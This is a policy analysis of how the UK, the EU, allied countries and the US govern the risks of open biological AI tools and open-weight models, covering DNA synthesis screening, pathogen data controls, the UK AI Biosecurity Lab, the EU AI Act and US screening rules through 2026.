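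Goldsmith proposes detecting misuse instead of restricting the release of models. He wants the United States to monitor online forums, including hidden ones, for people working together on dangerous open models, and to share what it learns with allies and even with China. He also wants common standards for screening what commercial and research laboratories are asked to make. He argues that terrorists could use these models against any country, so no government gains from their spread. But monitoring would miss someone who downloads a model and works alone, and intelligence agencies rarely tell a rival what they know, because doing so can reveal how they found out.

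The Chinese government may have its own reasons to want limits on open models. The Counterfactual notes that China has an elaborate system of internet censorship, yet is the leading distributor of models that anyone can run beyond the censors' reach. Relying on this would be a mistake, because open release also gives Chinese companies influence and users abroad. Most of the American measures in the essay would apply only if the US government concluded, for instance after standard tests, that open models posed an unacceptable risk. China would be more likely to accept that finding if its own scientists had helped to design the tests.

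### How to tell whether national limits work

Researchers could test the leakage argument by recording how long it takes, after a developer withholds a tool, for someone abroad to publish an open one that does the same job about as well. If this usually takes a few months, limits on release do little except deprive British scientists of some recognition. If it takes two or three years, the delay might give governments time to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance. RAND's planned observatory would be well placed to collect this data if it recorded the country and release date of every tool. The delay will probably differ between types of tool, and an average over all of them would hide the few cases where withholding works.

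The useful figure for DNA is the share of British orders that go to suppliers who don't screen. The government's survey of how far users and suppliers follow its screening guidance could provide a starting point. If a legal duty on British suppliers sent many more customers to companies abroad that don't screen, the duty would be failing, and a rule for buyers would make more sense. If customers mostly stayed, the UK would have shown other countries that their suppliers could survive the same rule.

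Data controls need a different test. Researchers could use harmless substitute tasks to compare models trained on the restricted British data with models trained abroad without it. If the foreign models did as well, the data was not worth restricting. If they lagged for years, Britain's control would have worked without other countries' agreement.

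## What the UK government has done

Since 2024 the UK government has issued voluntary guidance on DNA orders and genomic data, tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and put much larger sums into detecting and treating disease. It does not appear to have published any rule or guidance on releasing the weights of language models or biological tools. By autumn 2026 ministers were considering a law on DNA orders and had promised to look into one on AI and biology, but had introduced neither.

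The UK sensibly started with rules on DNA and data, because a country acting alone gets more from these than from limits on downloads. But developers of open biological tools still decide for themselves whether to publish them.

### Voluntary guidance, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 DSIT, then the UK's technology department, published screening guidance for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA and for the scientists who buy it. A government spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Britain was the second country to do this. The guidance is voluntary, but because it covers buyers as well as suppliers, it can influence British laboratories that order from abroad.

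DSIT acted on the recommendation of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023*, published on 8 July 2025. The panel was formerly the Biosecurity Leadership Council, whose members in 2024 included Sophie Rose of CLTR and Piers Millett of IBBIS. Outside advisers therefore had a direct route to the officials responsible. Their influence is harder to judge because the government had already suggested incentives for suppliers to check orders in its 2023 Strategy.

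The panel had met six times by July 2025. Its discussions helped DSIT choose five priorities: DNA screening, the security of biological data, a culture of safe innovation, scanning for new risks, and the combination of engineering biology with technologies such as AI and automation. The release of AI models would fit under the last, but DSIT did not list it separately.

The government also reported that it had set up a "standing capability", presumably mainly AISI, to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It said officials had worked with AI companies on thresholds for action, but did not say whether any developer of open models had taken part. With open weights, a threshold is useful only if the developer tests the model before publishing it.

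For the following year, ministers promised "proportionate policy solutions" to the risks from biological data and from combining engineering biology with new technologies. They also promised to put the screening guidance into practice, and to make it law if they thought this necessary. They wanted to reduce new risks "without stifling innovation and growth". CLTR gave a similar reason in 2024 for not asking for regulation of biological tools.

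### Ministers and Parliament in spring 2026

In spring 2026 ministers told Parliament that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Under this approach, the regulator for each field supervises what organisations do with AI, and the model's developer has few duties. For example, the medicines regulator checks drugs that companies design with AI, whoever made the model and whether or not its weights are open.

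Regulating AI at the point of use works when the user is an organisation with something to lose, such as a drug company that needs approval for its products or a hospital that faces inspections. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack has no regulator, and the authorities may learn of the use only after a crime. The closest equivalent to a point of use is the order for DNA, when a design leaves the computer. The government's general approach to AI therefore leads fairly naturally to DNA screening, not to restrictions on releasing model weights. Ministers left room for exceptions by saying "most" AI, and the most capable biological tools would be good candidates.

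The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, published a report on the strategy on 27 March 2026. It listed biosecurity and the "rapid and uncontrolled pace of emerging technologies" among the threats facing the UK, but none of the ten demands in its summary concerned biological weapons or AI's effect on them. The committee had taken written evidence from CLTR, and quoted the think tank welcoming the strategy's focus on resilience.

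In January 2026 DSIT declined to send a minister to the final hearing of the committee's inquiry, saying that each department should answer for the science and technology in its own area. The secretary of state later agreed to appear, but nobody could find a date before the committee published. DSIT was then the lead department for responsible innovation under the Biological Security Strategy, including the undecided questions on DNA and data, so members lost a chance to question its ministers about them.

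The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy concluded that outsiders could not properly scrutinise national security policy without knowing which department was responsible for what. It asked the government to publish a list assigning each commitment to a named minister. In a reply that the committee published on 24 June, the government wrote that national security was "not the remit of one department or minister". It had assigned lead departments internally, and it offered to update the committee in public and confidential sessions, but it did not agree to publish the list.

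A few weeks later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, so the list would have been out of date almost immediately. The break-up also made the committee's question more pressing, because someone had to take over DSIT's unfinished decisions.

### The implementation report of July 2026

Keir Starmer's government published the fullest official account of policy on 14 July 2026, in its last days. Ministers were blunter about the risk than in 2025, when they wrote that AI tools for science had "the potential to introduce new risks of misuse". They now wrote that technology was changing faster than "traditional policy frameworks can adapt", creating gaps in oversight and regulation. They also praised a University of Cambridge vaccine, which they called the first designed entirely by AI.

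The report does not mention open weights or otherwise discuss whether developers should publish their models. Ministers said they cannot disclose some of the work for national security reasons, so officials may have considered the question in private. But a secret assessment does not help an academic decide whether to publish a tool.

#### Genomic data

The government had published guidance to help the main UK holders of genomic data strengthen their safeguards. Over the following year it planned to put the guidance into practice, review how well it worked, and decide whether to make following it a legal duty.

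A legal duty to safeguard UK genomic data would be a form of data control, but perhaps not the kind that Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed for pathogen data. The government did not define "UK genomic data", but the phrase most naturally refers to the DNA of people in Britain. Safeguards on that data would protect privacy and make the records harder for a foreign state to steal, but they would do little to stop a biological tool from being trained on pathogen data. The duty could still be a useful start, because a later government could extend it to pathogen data more easily than it could write a new law.

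In the same report, ministers set the goal of building "the most comprehensive and secure pathogen data sets in the world". A central catalogue lists 49 important pathogen datasets, and officials plan to add more than 70. Departments are to share data with one another unless they have a good reason not to.

Most of this information comes from monitoring disease in people, animals, food and sewage, so it probably belongs at the lower levels of Bloomfield and colleagues' scale. Linking it to laboratory measurements of how particular variants behave would make it more sensitive. The government could write access rules for its own collections without an Act of Parliament, and doing so would also test whether such rules slow public health work.

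#### DNA orders

Officials had surveyed DNA buyers and suppliers to find out how many follow the 2024 guidance. The government did not publish the results in the report, but said it would use them to update its approach and then "determine" whether to make the guidance law. In 2025 it had promised to make the guidance law if necessary, and a year later it had still not decided whether to do so.

Collecting evidence first is reasonable, since a law may be unnecessary if nearly everyone already complies. But a high compliance rate would not prove a law unnecessary, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, and companies that ignore the guidance may be the least likely to answer a government survey.

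#### A possible law on AI and biology

Ministers also planned to "scope options to legislate" to carry out the Biological Security Strategy's recommendations, including to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". This is the closest the government has come to proposing controls on biological tools.

Scoping options means working out what a law might contain, and ministers promised to legislate only "as soon as parliamentary time allows", so a bill is still a long way off. The phrase "AI-enabled biological capabilities" could cover a protein design tool, a chatbot that helps with experiments, or an automated laboratory. A law with that scope could limit the release of open weights or deal only with DNA orders. The 2023 Strategy makes no recommendation on who may publish a model, so a law that only carried out its recommendations would probably not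 restrict open release.

Policy on AI and biology appears to have been the part of the work furthest behind, judging by how ministers described their earlier promises. In 2025 they promised policies on biological data and on combining engineering biology with new technologies. In 2026 they said that commitment covered the misuse of biological data and the screening guidance, but didn't mention the new technologies. The only progress they listed specifically on AI and biology was a set of published reports, chiefly AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which mostly covers language models. They planned a second edition to help with policy on AI and biology.

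#### Research grants and physical materials

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has updated its statement on research that others could misuse. The statement gives definitions and examples, and sets out what UKRI expects of the people and organisations it funds. It could become an easy way to influence open biological tools, but ministers did not say whether the examples include AI models. If they do not, a biologist could follow the statement in the laboratory without considering how others might misuse a model's weights.

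The government seemed more willing to regulate materials than open AI models. After the inquiry into the 2024 Southport attack, it promised to review how easily people can get plants containing lethal toxins, and to consider whether regulation would be feasible and proportionate. It was also funding a project to test the security of pathogens and toxins for weaknesses. Officials have long experience of controlling substances and can point to a real case, while nobody has yet publicly shown an attack that depended on an open biological tool.

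#### Spending on detection and response

Most of the money went to defences that work against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, whether or not an attacker used AI. The government announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres: £1 billion for animal health laboratories at Weybridge, £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and £250 million for the UK Health Security Agency's planned site at Harlow. About £1 billion more supported a new pandemic strategy.

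The surveillance plans partly matched what Blair and Hague had proposed in 2025. Eight large hospital sites were sending genetic data from patient samples to a national platform, which had processed more than 6,000 samples. Over the winter, the system found microbes that might have caused the patient's illness in over 90% of about 900 samples. For the next year, officials planned to expand sewage monitoring to hospitals and transport sites, and to sample the air in crowded places. Blair and Hague had wanted sewage monitoring at airports and seaports, which the transport sites may include.

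Officials were also learning to tell whether a germ came from a laboratory, which the government calls microbial forensics. The government had spent £1.5 million on research in this field and held a first computer exercise on detecting genetic engineering. It expected the system to begin operating in 2027. The work supports the kind of deterrence that RAND recommends.

Ministers had separately announced £115 million to defend the country against threats from AI. The work included using AI to improve biological security and reducing the risks from autonomous AI agents. The report does not give the share for biology.

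### Plans for a law on DNA screening

Burnham's government inherited these promises but did not have to keep them. A month after it took office, unnamed people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons (The Straits Times, August 2026). One option was to amend existing laws to cover DNA screening. A government spokesperson did not confirm the plans but told Bloomberg that officials were weighing "what more may be needed".

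Bloomberg described this as regulating the use of AI in gene synthesis. The option its sources outlined is broader, because companies would have to check that their customers were legitimate whether or not anyone had used AI. It would not impose any duties on model developers.

Companies would also have to tell the authorities about warning signs, such as a request for a worrying sequence. If every British supplier had to report such requests, officials might notice someone approaching several suppliers.

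The sources did not say how a law would define a worrying sequence, or whether it would cover orders from abroad or benchtop machines. A poor definition could leave officials with more reports about vaccine research than they could handle.

Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and research institutes that hold large collections of genome data. This is the only reported British idea that would affect what models learn. Training on an institute's data could make a company's model much better at biology, and the company could take that ability abroad in the model's weights.

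The sources did not say whether ministers would block partnerships, set conditions on them, or ask institutes to report them. They mentioned only AI companies, so the idea might not cover a university group that trains an open tool on the same data. This would be a large omission, since university groups make most open biological tools. A rule based on the sensitivity of the data would cover both companies and university groups.

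### The National AI Biosecurity Initiative

The new government took its largest step on 24 October 2026, four days before its budget, when ministers announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens. AISI received a further £120 million for all its AI work, not just biology.

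OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million more, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, with access to its most capable relevant models through a biodefence programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that makes biological AI models, will collaborate on research and offer access to some of their models, but the announcement gives no sum for either company.

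Some news reports gave these figures in euros. For example, Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg story in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, put the lab's public funding at 100 million euros, or $134 million. The government's own figures are in pounds, and the dollar conversion also matches the pound's exchange rate. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, correctly uses pounds.

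The government advertised the lab as having up to £300 million, but only £100 million of that is public money. The rest would be non-cash contributions from companies. Credits cost a company much less to provide than their list price suggests, and the lab cannot use them to pay virologists or buy equipment. They are still valuable for research that uses a lot of AI, but the £100 million is a better guide to how much laboratory work the lab can do.

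#### The lab and open models

The lab's mission is to use the most advanced AI to strengthen biosecurity, beginning with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit organisation, not a regulator. Its one stated role in regulation is to work with the medicines regulator on health emergencies and AI-designed medicines. The Cabinet Office announcement does not cover whether developers should publish their models.

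Its mission does include helping the UK to "prevent" biological threats, so its scientists could choose to study open models later, although the government has not asked them to. They include biologists and have access to leading closed language models, so they could test whether open models perform the same tasks equally well. This would help to show how far behind open models are in biology.

The lab may also have to decide whether to release its own tools. If it trains a biological tool to spot new pathogens, health agencies in poorer countries would benefit from being able to download it for free, but so might someone trying to avoid detection. NTI's framework would give the lab a way to decide. Because a public body created it, the lab could also set an example for university groups that have nobody to advise them.

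The lab is a less convincing judge of open models in general because its backers OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and compete with companies that publish theirs. Anthropic's head of international affairs, Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This doesn't make the lab's research wrong, but if it recommended limits on open weights, critics could fairly point out that its sponsors would gain. AISI has more public money and would be better placed to give that advice.

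The lab also depends on access that a company or a foreign government can withdraw, as President Trump's instruction to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the lab, he said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Using open-weight models would protect the lab against a sudden loss of access.

#### Public money for open models

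The state also funds open AI directly. UKRI is investing up to £60 million in two AI research labs, led by University College London and the University of Oxford. One will focus on open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The funding is for AI in general, and nothing suggests that the lab will make biological tools.

A model that runs on ordinary computers is useful to small firms, schools and scientists without large budgets, but nobody can monitor how it is used. UKRI expects the people it funds to consider misuse, so it can already ask the lab to test its models for biological risk before publishing them. The filtering method that AISI, Oxford and EleutherAI tested would be an obvious safeguard to try, because it is cheap and the lab will presumably train some models itself.

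Reid describes a wider pattern in which the government forms new institutions outside its departments to study, monitor and use AI. These bodies can hire specialists quickly and often keep companies' trust. AISI can find that an open model is dangerous, and the new lab can develop a vaccine against a pathogen someone makes with it, but only ministers and Parliament can make rules for developers.

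### The position of a British developer in late 2026

Suppose a group at a British university has built a tool that designs viral vectors for gene therapy and plans to publish the weights with its paper.

A UK research group that builds a biological AI tool has to meet UKRI's expectations on misuse if UKRI paid for the research. If the group trained the tool on data from one of the main holders of genomic data, the holder may have checked who was asking and why. The group does not have to tell the government about the tool or have anyone test it, so AISI may never hear of it. No official guidelines explain which abilities should worry the group, or when it would be better to offer the tool through a website than to release it openly. The group could use NTI's framework or ask its university for advice, but it could also publish the tool without doing either.

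After the tool is released, a user who wants to make one of its designs will probably order DNA. A British supplier that follows the voluntary guidance will check the sequence and the customer. If Parliament passes the law that Bloomberg described, every British supplier will have to do so. That would be an improvement, but it would not affect the group that published the tool.

The new law on AI and biology could change this, depending on what ministers put in it. They gave themselves until July 2027 to work out the options and decide whether the guidance on DNA and genomic data should become law. The October package included no decision on either.

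### How the response compares with CLTR's advice

The government has responded more fully to advice about DNA than to CLTR's 2024 advice on biological tools. One reason may be that there are far fewer DNA suppliers than makers of biological tools for officials to deal with.

The government's work on AI has also concentrated on language models, which AISI can test more easily and safely. According to a 2026 job advert, AISI's chemical and biological team studies how AI can assist misuse and how well technical safeguards work. CLTR wanted this kind of research, but it is unclear how much of it concerns specialised biological tools.

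The government has not issued guidelines for developers of biological tools. This is the easiest gap to defend, because CLTR itself wanted an assessment first, but also the easiest to fill. The Global Risk Index has since provided a first assessment, and NTI has published a framework that officials could adapt. Voluntary guidelines would need no parliamentary time and would have cost very little compared with the October package.

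| CLTR's advice in 2024 | What the government has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly assess the risks from biological tools | Set up a standing capability to evaluate AI-assisted misuse. AISI has published one report, mostly on language models. RAND Europe and CLTR produced the main rating of biological tools. | Partly done |
| Fund research on safeguards for biological tools | AISI studies technical safeguards and helped to test data filtering in open language models. The July 2026 report lists no research programme on safeguards for biological tools. | Partly done |
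| Write voluntary guidelines for developers of biological tools | Published guidance for DNA suppliers and buyers and for holders of genomic data. UKRI updated its expectations on misuse. No known guidelines cover the release of biological tools. | Not done |

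## What allied advisers and governments have done

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have decided who may publish a biological tool, so the British group with the viral vector tool could publish it from a university in Munich or Boston almost as freely as from one at home. Both have gone further than the UK on other parts of the problem. The European Union has put legal duties on developers of the most capable language models, including open ones. The United States has ordered scientists who take federal money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, with penalties for breaking the rule.

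### Open language models under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. A developer must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

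An open model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the Act's threshold. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model is open, although protecting it against theft achieves little once its weights are public.

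Exempting small open models from documentation has little effect on biosecurity, because documentation does not stop anyone from misusing a model. The duties that could prevent harm apply only above the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and they apply equally to open and closed models. This leaves a gap for an open model trained efficiently enough to perform as well as larger ones while staying below the threshold. Its developer has none of these duties unless the Commission notices the model and designates it.

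A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duties. Signatories must always assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. That risk covers both lowering the barriers for malicious people and increasing the harm they could do, the same two effects that Sandbrink distinguished in 2023. Signatories must also consider how they plan to release a model and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They commit not to release a model if they judge the risk unacceptable.

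The code is the closest thing the allies have to a legal limit on open language models. Its weakness is that each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, so a cautious company and a careless one could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

Özcan and colleagues report that the code encourages developers to put safeguards in place before releasing an open model, document it clearly and warn the people who will build on it, since developers cannot easily monitor the model after release. This is sensible, because the Act places few duties on people who build on a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the law relies on the original developer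 to anticipate it.

Özcan and colleagues note reports that Mistral, a French developer of open language models, had committed to the code, while Meta, another open-weight developer, declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Act also covers foreign developers who put a model on the European market, so in principle it applies to the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models, but a Chinese company with no European business has little to fear from a fine.

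### Why most biological tools fall outside the Act

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A tool that proposes protein sequences would usually not meet the condition on outputs, however large it is. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, as most academic biological tools are. The code of practice explains only the duties for general-purpose models, so it leaves out the same tools.

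Zakaria has made the general point that existing AI rules rely on content filters and refusals, which suit language models but not tools that work directly on proteins and genomes. Many biological tools also need so little computing power that hardware controls do not affect them.

The Act covers biological tools indirectly. The code asks signatories to consider which other software a model can use, so a company that lets its AI agent run protein design tools should assess what the two can do together. This duty falls on the agent's maker, and the academics who published the protein tool would have no obligations to the regulator.

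### The proposed European Biotech Act

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025), which would add checks on physical materials. Its main purpose is economic. The case for the law starts from Europe's trouble turning good science into products, and the proposal reports that 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public in the previous six years chose stock exchanges outside the EU.

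The European Commission treats biosecurity partly as a problem of the single market. Member states have different rules on screening orders for products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, and some have none. The Commission argues that this raises companies' costs, puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage and weakens prevention. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a supplier in one country could no longer undercut another by skipping the checks.

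The proposed EU Biotech Act would require companies to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products, and would also cover benchtop machines that make DNA, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Sellers would have to verify that a buyer has a legitimate need, according to HLC's *An overview of the new EU Biotech Act*. The proposal also includes measures to detect biological threats earlier.

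It mostly treats AI as something to encourage. White & Case describe plans for trusted environments for testing AI and for "data quality accelerators" that would help developers get better biological data. Bloomfield and colleagues would want the most sensitive pathogen measurements kept out of any such scheme.

The most relevant part for open biological tools is a new Advisory Group on Biosecurity, which would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology. An EU body would then have a reason to examine the tools that the AI Act does not cover. Monitoring would impose no obligations on developers, but the group could recommend rules later. It would also be a natural place for Europe to maintain something like the Global Risk Index.

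None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described it as a proposal in April. The text applies to health biotechnology, which the Commission defines to include veterinary medicine, plant health and the research behind products. The Commission planned a further initiative in 2026 for the rest of biotechnology. A British supplier with EU customers would probably have to follow the EU's rules on those sales, whatever the UK Parliament decides.

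### France, the Netherlands and Germany

All three countries apply the AI Act, and each has a national body that advises on biosecurity. France's Conseil national consultatif pour la biosécurité (national advisory council for biosecurity) brings scientists and officials together to discuss research that others could misuse. The Dutch Biosecurity Office, part of the public health institute RIVM, helps laboratories keep dangerous organisms secure and recognise dual-use work. Both bodies grew out of concern about pathogens and laboratories, so AI models developed without handling pathogens don't fit easily within their role, although the people who make biological tools often work in the same institutes.

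Germany's arrangement suits open biological tools better. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, run a joint committee on research with security risks. It supports ethics commissions at universities and research institutes, which scientists can consult about a project. Under the two organisations' recommendations, which apply to every field of research, a scientist may sometimes need to limit or forgo publication.

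A group in Germany with a new protein design tool could take its plan to a commission of colleagues who are used to judging dual-use research before it uploads the weights. The commission can only advise, but it gives developers access to people qualified to discuss the risk, which Carter and Butchello found many lack. The commissions would work better with a shared list of worrying abilities to check against, since a small university is unlikely to have an expert on misuse of biological AI.

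### Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Like the UK, each of these countries has a public AI safety institute. The institutes concentrate on general-purpose models, and none licenses models or can forbid a release. They could share the work of testing for biological risk. Laboratory trials are slow, and an institute in Tokyo or Seoul could test new open language models while AISI ran a trial of something else.

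South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce risks from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the Act covers fewer models, and it doesn't cover any biological tools. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation from companies.

Canada has an advantage in controlling the laboratory work that follows computer-based design. Its law on human pathogens and toxins covers private as well as publicly funded laboratories, so a company would need a licence to test a design on a dangerous organism. The law would not affect someone who only downloaded a tool.

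The Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore has helped bring the evidence on biological tools to the region, including through a webinar in January 2026 at which Zakaria presented the Global Risk Index. She argued for acting on the Index, but she was speaking for herself and not for the Centre. The regional audience matters because biological tools come from dozens of countries, while much of the discussion about restricting them has taken place in London, Brussels and Washington.

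### The US National Academies' report

The United States has the fullest set of official advice. In 2025, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on AI in the life sciences. It was mostly about biological AI tools, and its main findings do not distinguish open tools from closed ones.

The expert committee asked how much AI adds to three harmful uses of biology:

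| Harmful use | What the committee concluded in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing molecules such as toxins | Tools can already do this, but the harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | Tools may predict some relevant features, but data is scarce and the biology is complicated |
| Designing a new virus | No available tool could do it, and no suitable training data was known to exist |

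The committee thought AI helped most with ideas and designs. Someone still had to make and test the designs, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. The committee expected automated laboratories to reduce the protection this difficulty provided in future.

The conclusion about viruses was soon out of date. Later in 2025 the Stanford and Arc Institute team made working bacteriophages from AI-designed genomes. Phages infect only bacteria, so this does not refute the committee's concern about epidemics, but it shows that even a careful statement about what AI cannot do may soon become false.

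The committee had expected change, and its most useful recommendation was an "if-then" strategy. The defence department and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for particular developments that would each trigger an assessment. For example, if someone published data clearly linking viral sequences to the severity of disease, officials would test whether AI models could now predict or design that property. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", they would assess whether it could help make a weapon.

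The committee treated new data as the earliest warning of a new ability, because a model usually cannot learn something until somebody has measured it. Officials could then anticipate some dangerous tools before anyone built them. The Global Risk Index, by comparison, mostly identifies tools after release.

The phage experiment also showed that the trigger's wording is open to interpretation. Some of the designs were new viruses that could reproduce, but most failed. One expert might call this far from predictable, while another might say that a team willing to test hundreds of designs can count on a result. A trigger meant to force officials to act needs a number. The lack of agreed thresholds is a wider problem. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for NTI, Teran (2026) reports that several experts complained that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk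 is acceptable, so the results could not guide policy.

On data, the National Academies leaned towards openness. They asked federal funders to create public datasets suited to AI, develop advanced biological tools and treat biological databases as strategic assets. This can be compatible with the plan by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues to restrict some pathogen data. The Academies explain that a dataset can have access controls and meet scientific standards for being easy to find and reuse, so a government could build a large public collection and require an application for access to a small, sensitive part of it.

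### Support for open models in Washington

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported open models and called for controls on DNA synthesis. It left the decision to release a model's weights to the developer and said government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because American open models could become the standard that other countries use. It also warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules" (quoted in Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

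The plan's remedies mostly apply after someone has a design. Federally funded institutions would have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders, and suppliers would share information about suspicious customers. The federal centre that tests AI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. If the government wants people everywhere to download American models, it makes sense to rely on checks elsewhere. But the plan relies heavily on DNA screening, which open protein design tools are weakening.

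In the United States, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress in April 2025 to pass a narrow law on the gravest risks. The law would have set standards for evaluating AI models, extended federal oversight of dual-use research to computer-based work and private companies, and created a process for deciding which sensitive datasets should be available only through managed access. It would not have prohibited open release, but developers of dangerous tools would have faced a review.

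In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting where experts discussed the risks with staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. Several experts focused on language models and others on biological tools, for much the same reasons as Sandbrink. The Belfer Center thought the most immediate danger was that both language models and open biological tools lower barriers, and it called American policy too reactive.

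The administration has intervened over access to particular models, but these were closed, and such interventions work only because one company holds the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and Teran reports that the White House asked the company not to release it more widely. The president's instruction to Anthropic about foreign users followed in June.

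Companies have also restricted access on their own initiative. For example, Teran notes that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a closed language model for biology, to approved partners such as Moderna. Meanwhile, American universities keep publishing strong open tools. In December 2025, the University of Washington released an open-source protein design tool that was about ten times faster than its predecessor. If a gap develops between open and proprietary tools, Teran expects private data to be the main reason, because companies can pay for measurements that academics do not have.

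### American rules on research and data

In July 2026 the White House set a policy that stops federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, says in its guidance, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

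The policy covers AI-designed organisms only when someone plans to make them. Nextgov quotes the rule that purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if it develops models or uses them to design new agents. The rule makes an exception for research involving an organisation the government considers to be of concern. A federally funded laboratory could therefore train a tool on viral data, use it to design new variants and publish the weights. The policy would apply once the laboratory proposed to build a variant through work that met the definition of dangerous research.

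The rule is clear and fairly easy to enforce, because making an organism takes a laboratory and a budget, but it is the opposite of what Johns Hopkins advised. It protects the public from an accident in the first laboratory, but it doesn't deter someone who downloads the tool and has no federal grant to lose. The White House promised an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, including computational research. That group could adopt the Academies' if-then strategy if it had thresholds and permission to act on them.

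The US government has been stricter about data it holds. A presidential order of November 2025, meant to advance American work on AI and biology, requires "uniform and stringent" processes for giving outside collaborators access to data. Teran takes this as a sign that even publicly sponsored work may not be open. The order seems aimed more at keeping an advantage over rivals than at biosecurity, so it may tightly restrict commercially valuable data while hazardous data that is already public stays available. Still, its procedures for vetting collaborators would be useful for any later effort to protect pathogen data.

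### Screening for scientists with federal money

In April 2024, the first US screening framework required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that checked orders. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

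The new policy, NSTM-6, is much stronger than the old one. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week later, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them, whereas the old system let suppliers vouch for themselves.

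The policy also closes much of the gap that benchtop machines leave in screening. A machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule applies only to machines that federally funded scientists buy.

A scientist who breaks the policy's rules could immediately lose all federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to make sure their staff comply. Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

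Their caution is understandable. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a later president could change it, and NIST can do its part only if Congress funds it. Most importantly, the policy doesn't cover anyone without a federal grant. A small company that uses an open biological tool to design proteins and pays for its DNA with private investment may buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. A supplier that serves only customers like this has little reason to pay for screening.

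### The Senate bill, S.3741

A bill now before Congress, S.3741, would cover that company. Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026 and announced it on 4 February. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) presented it as a way to keep biotechnology away from "bad actors" without giving up American leadership.

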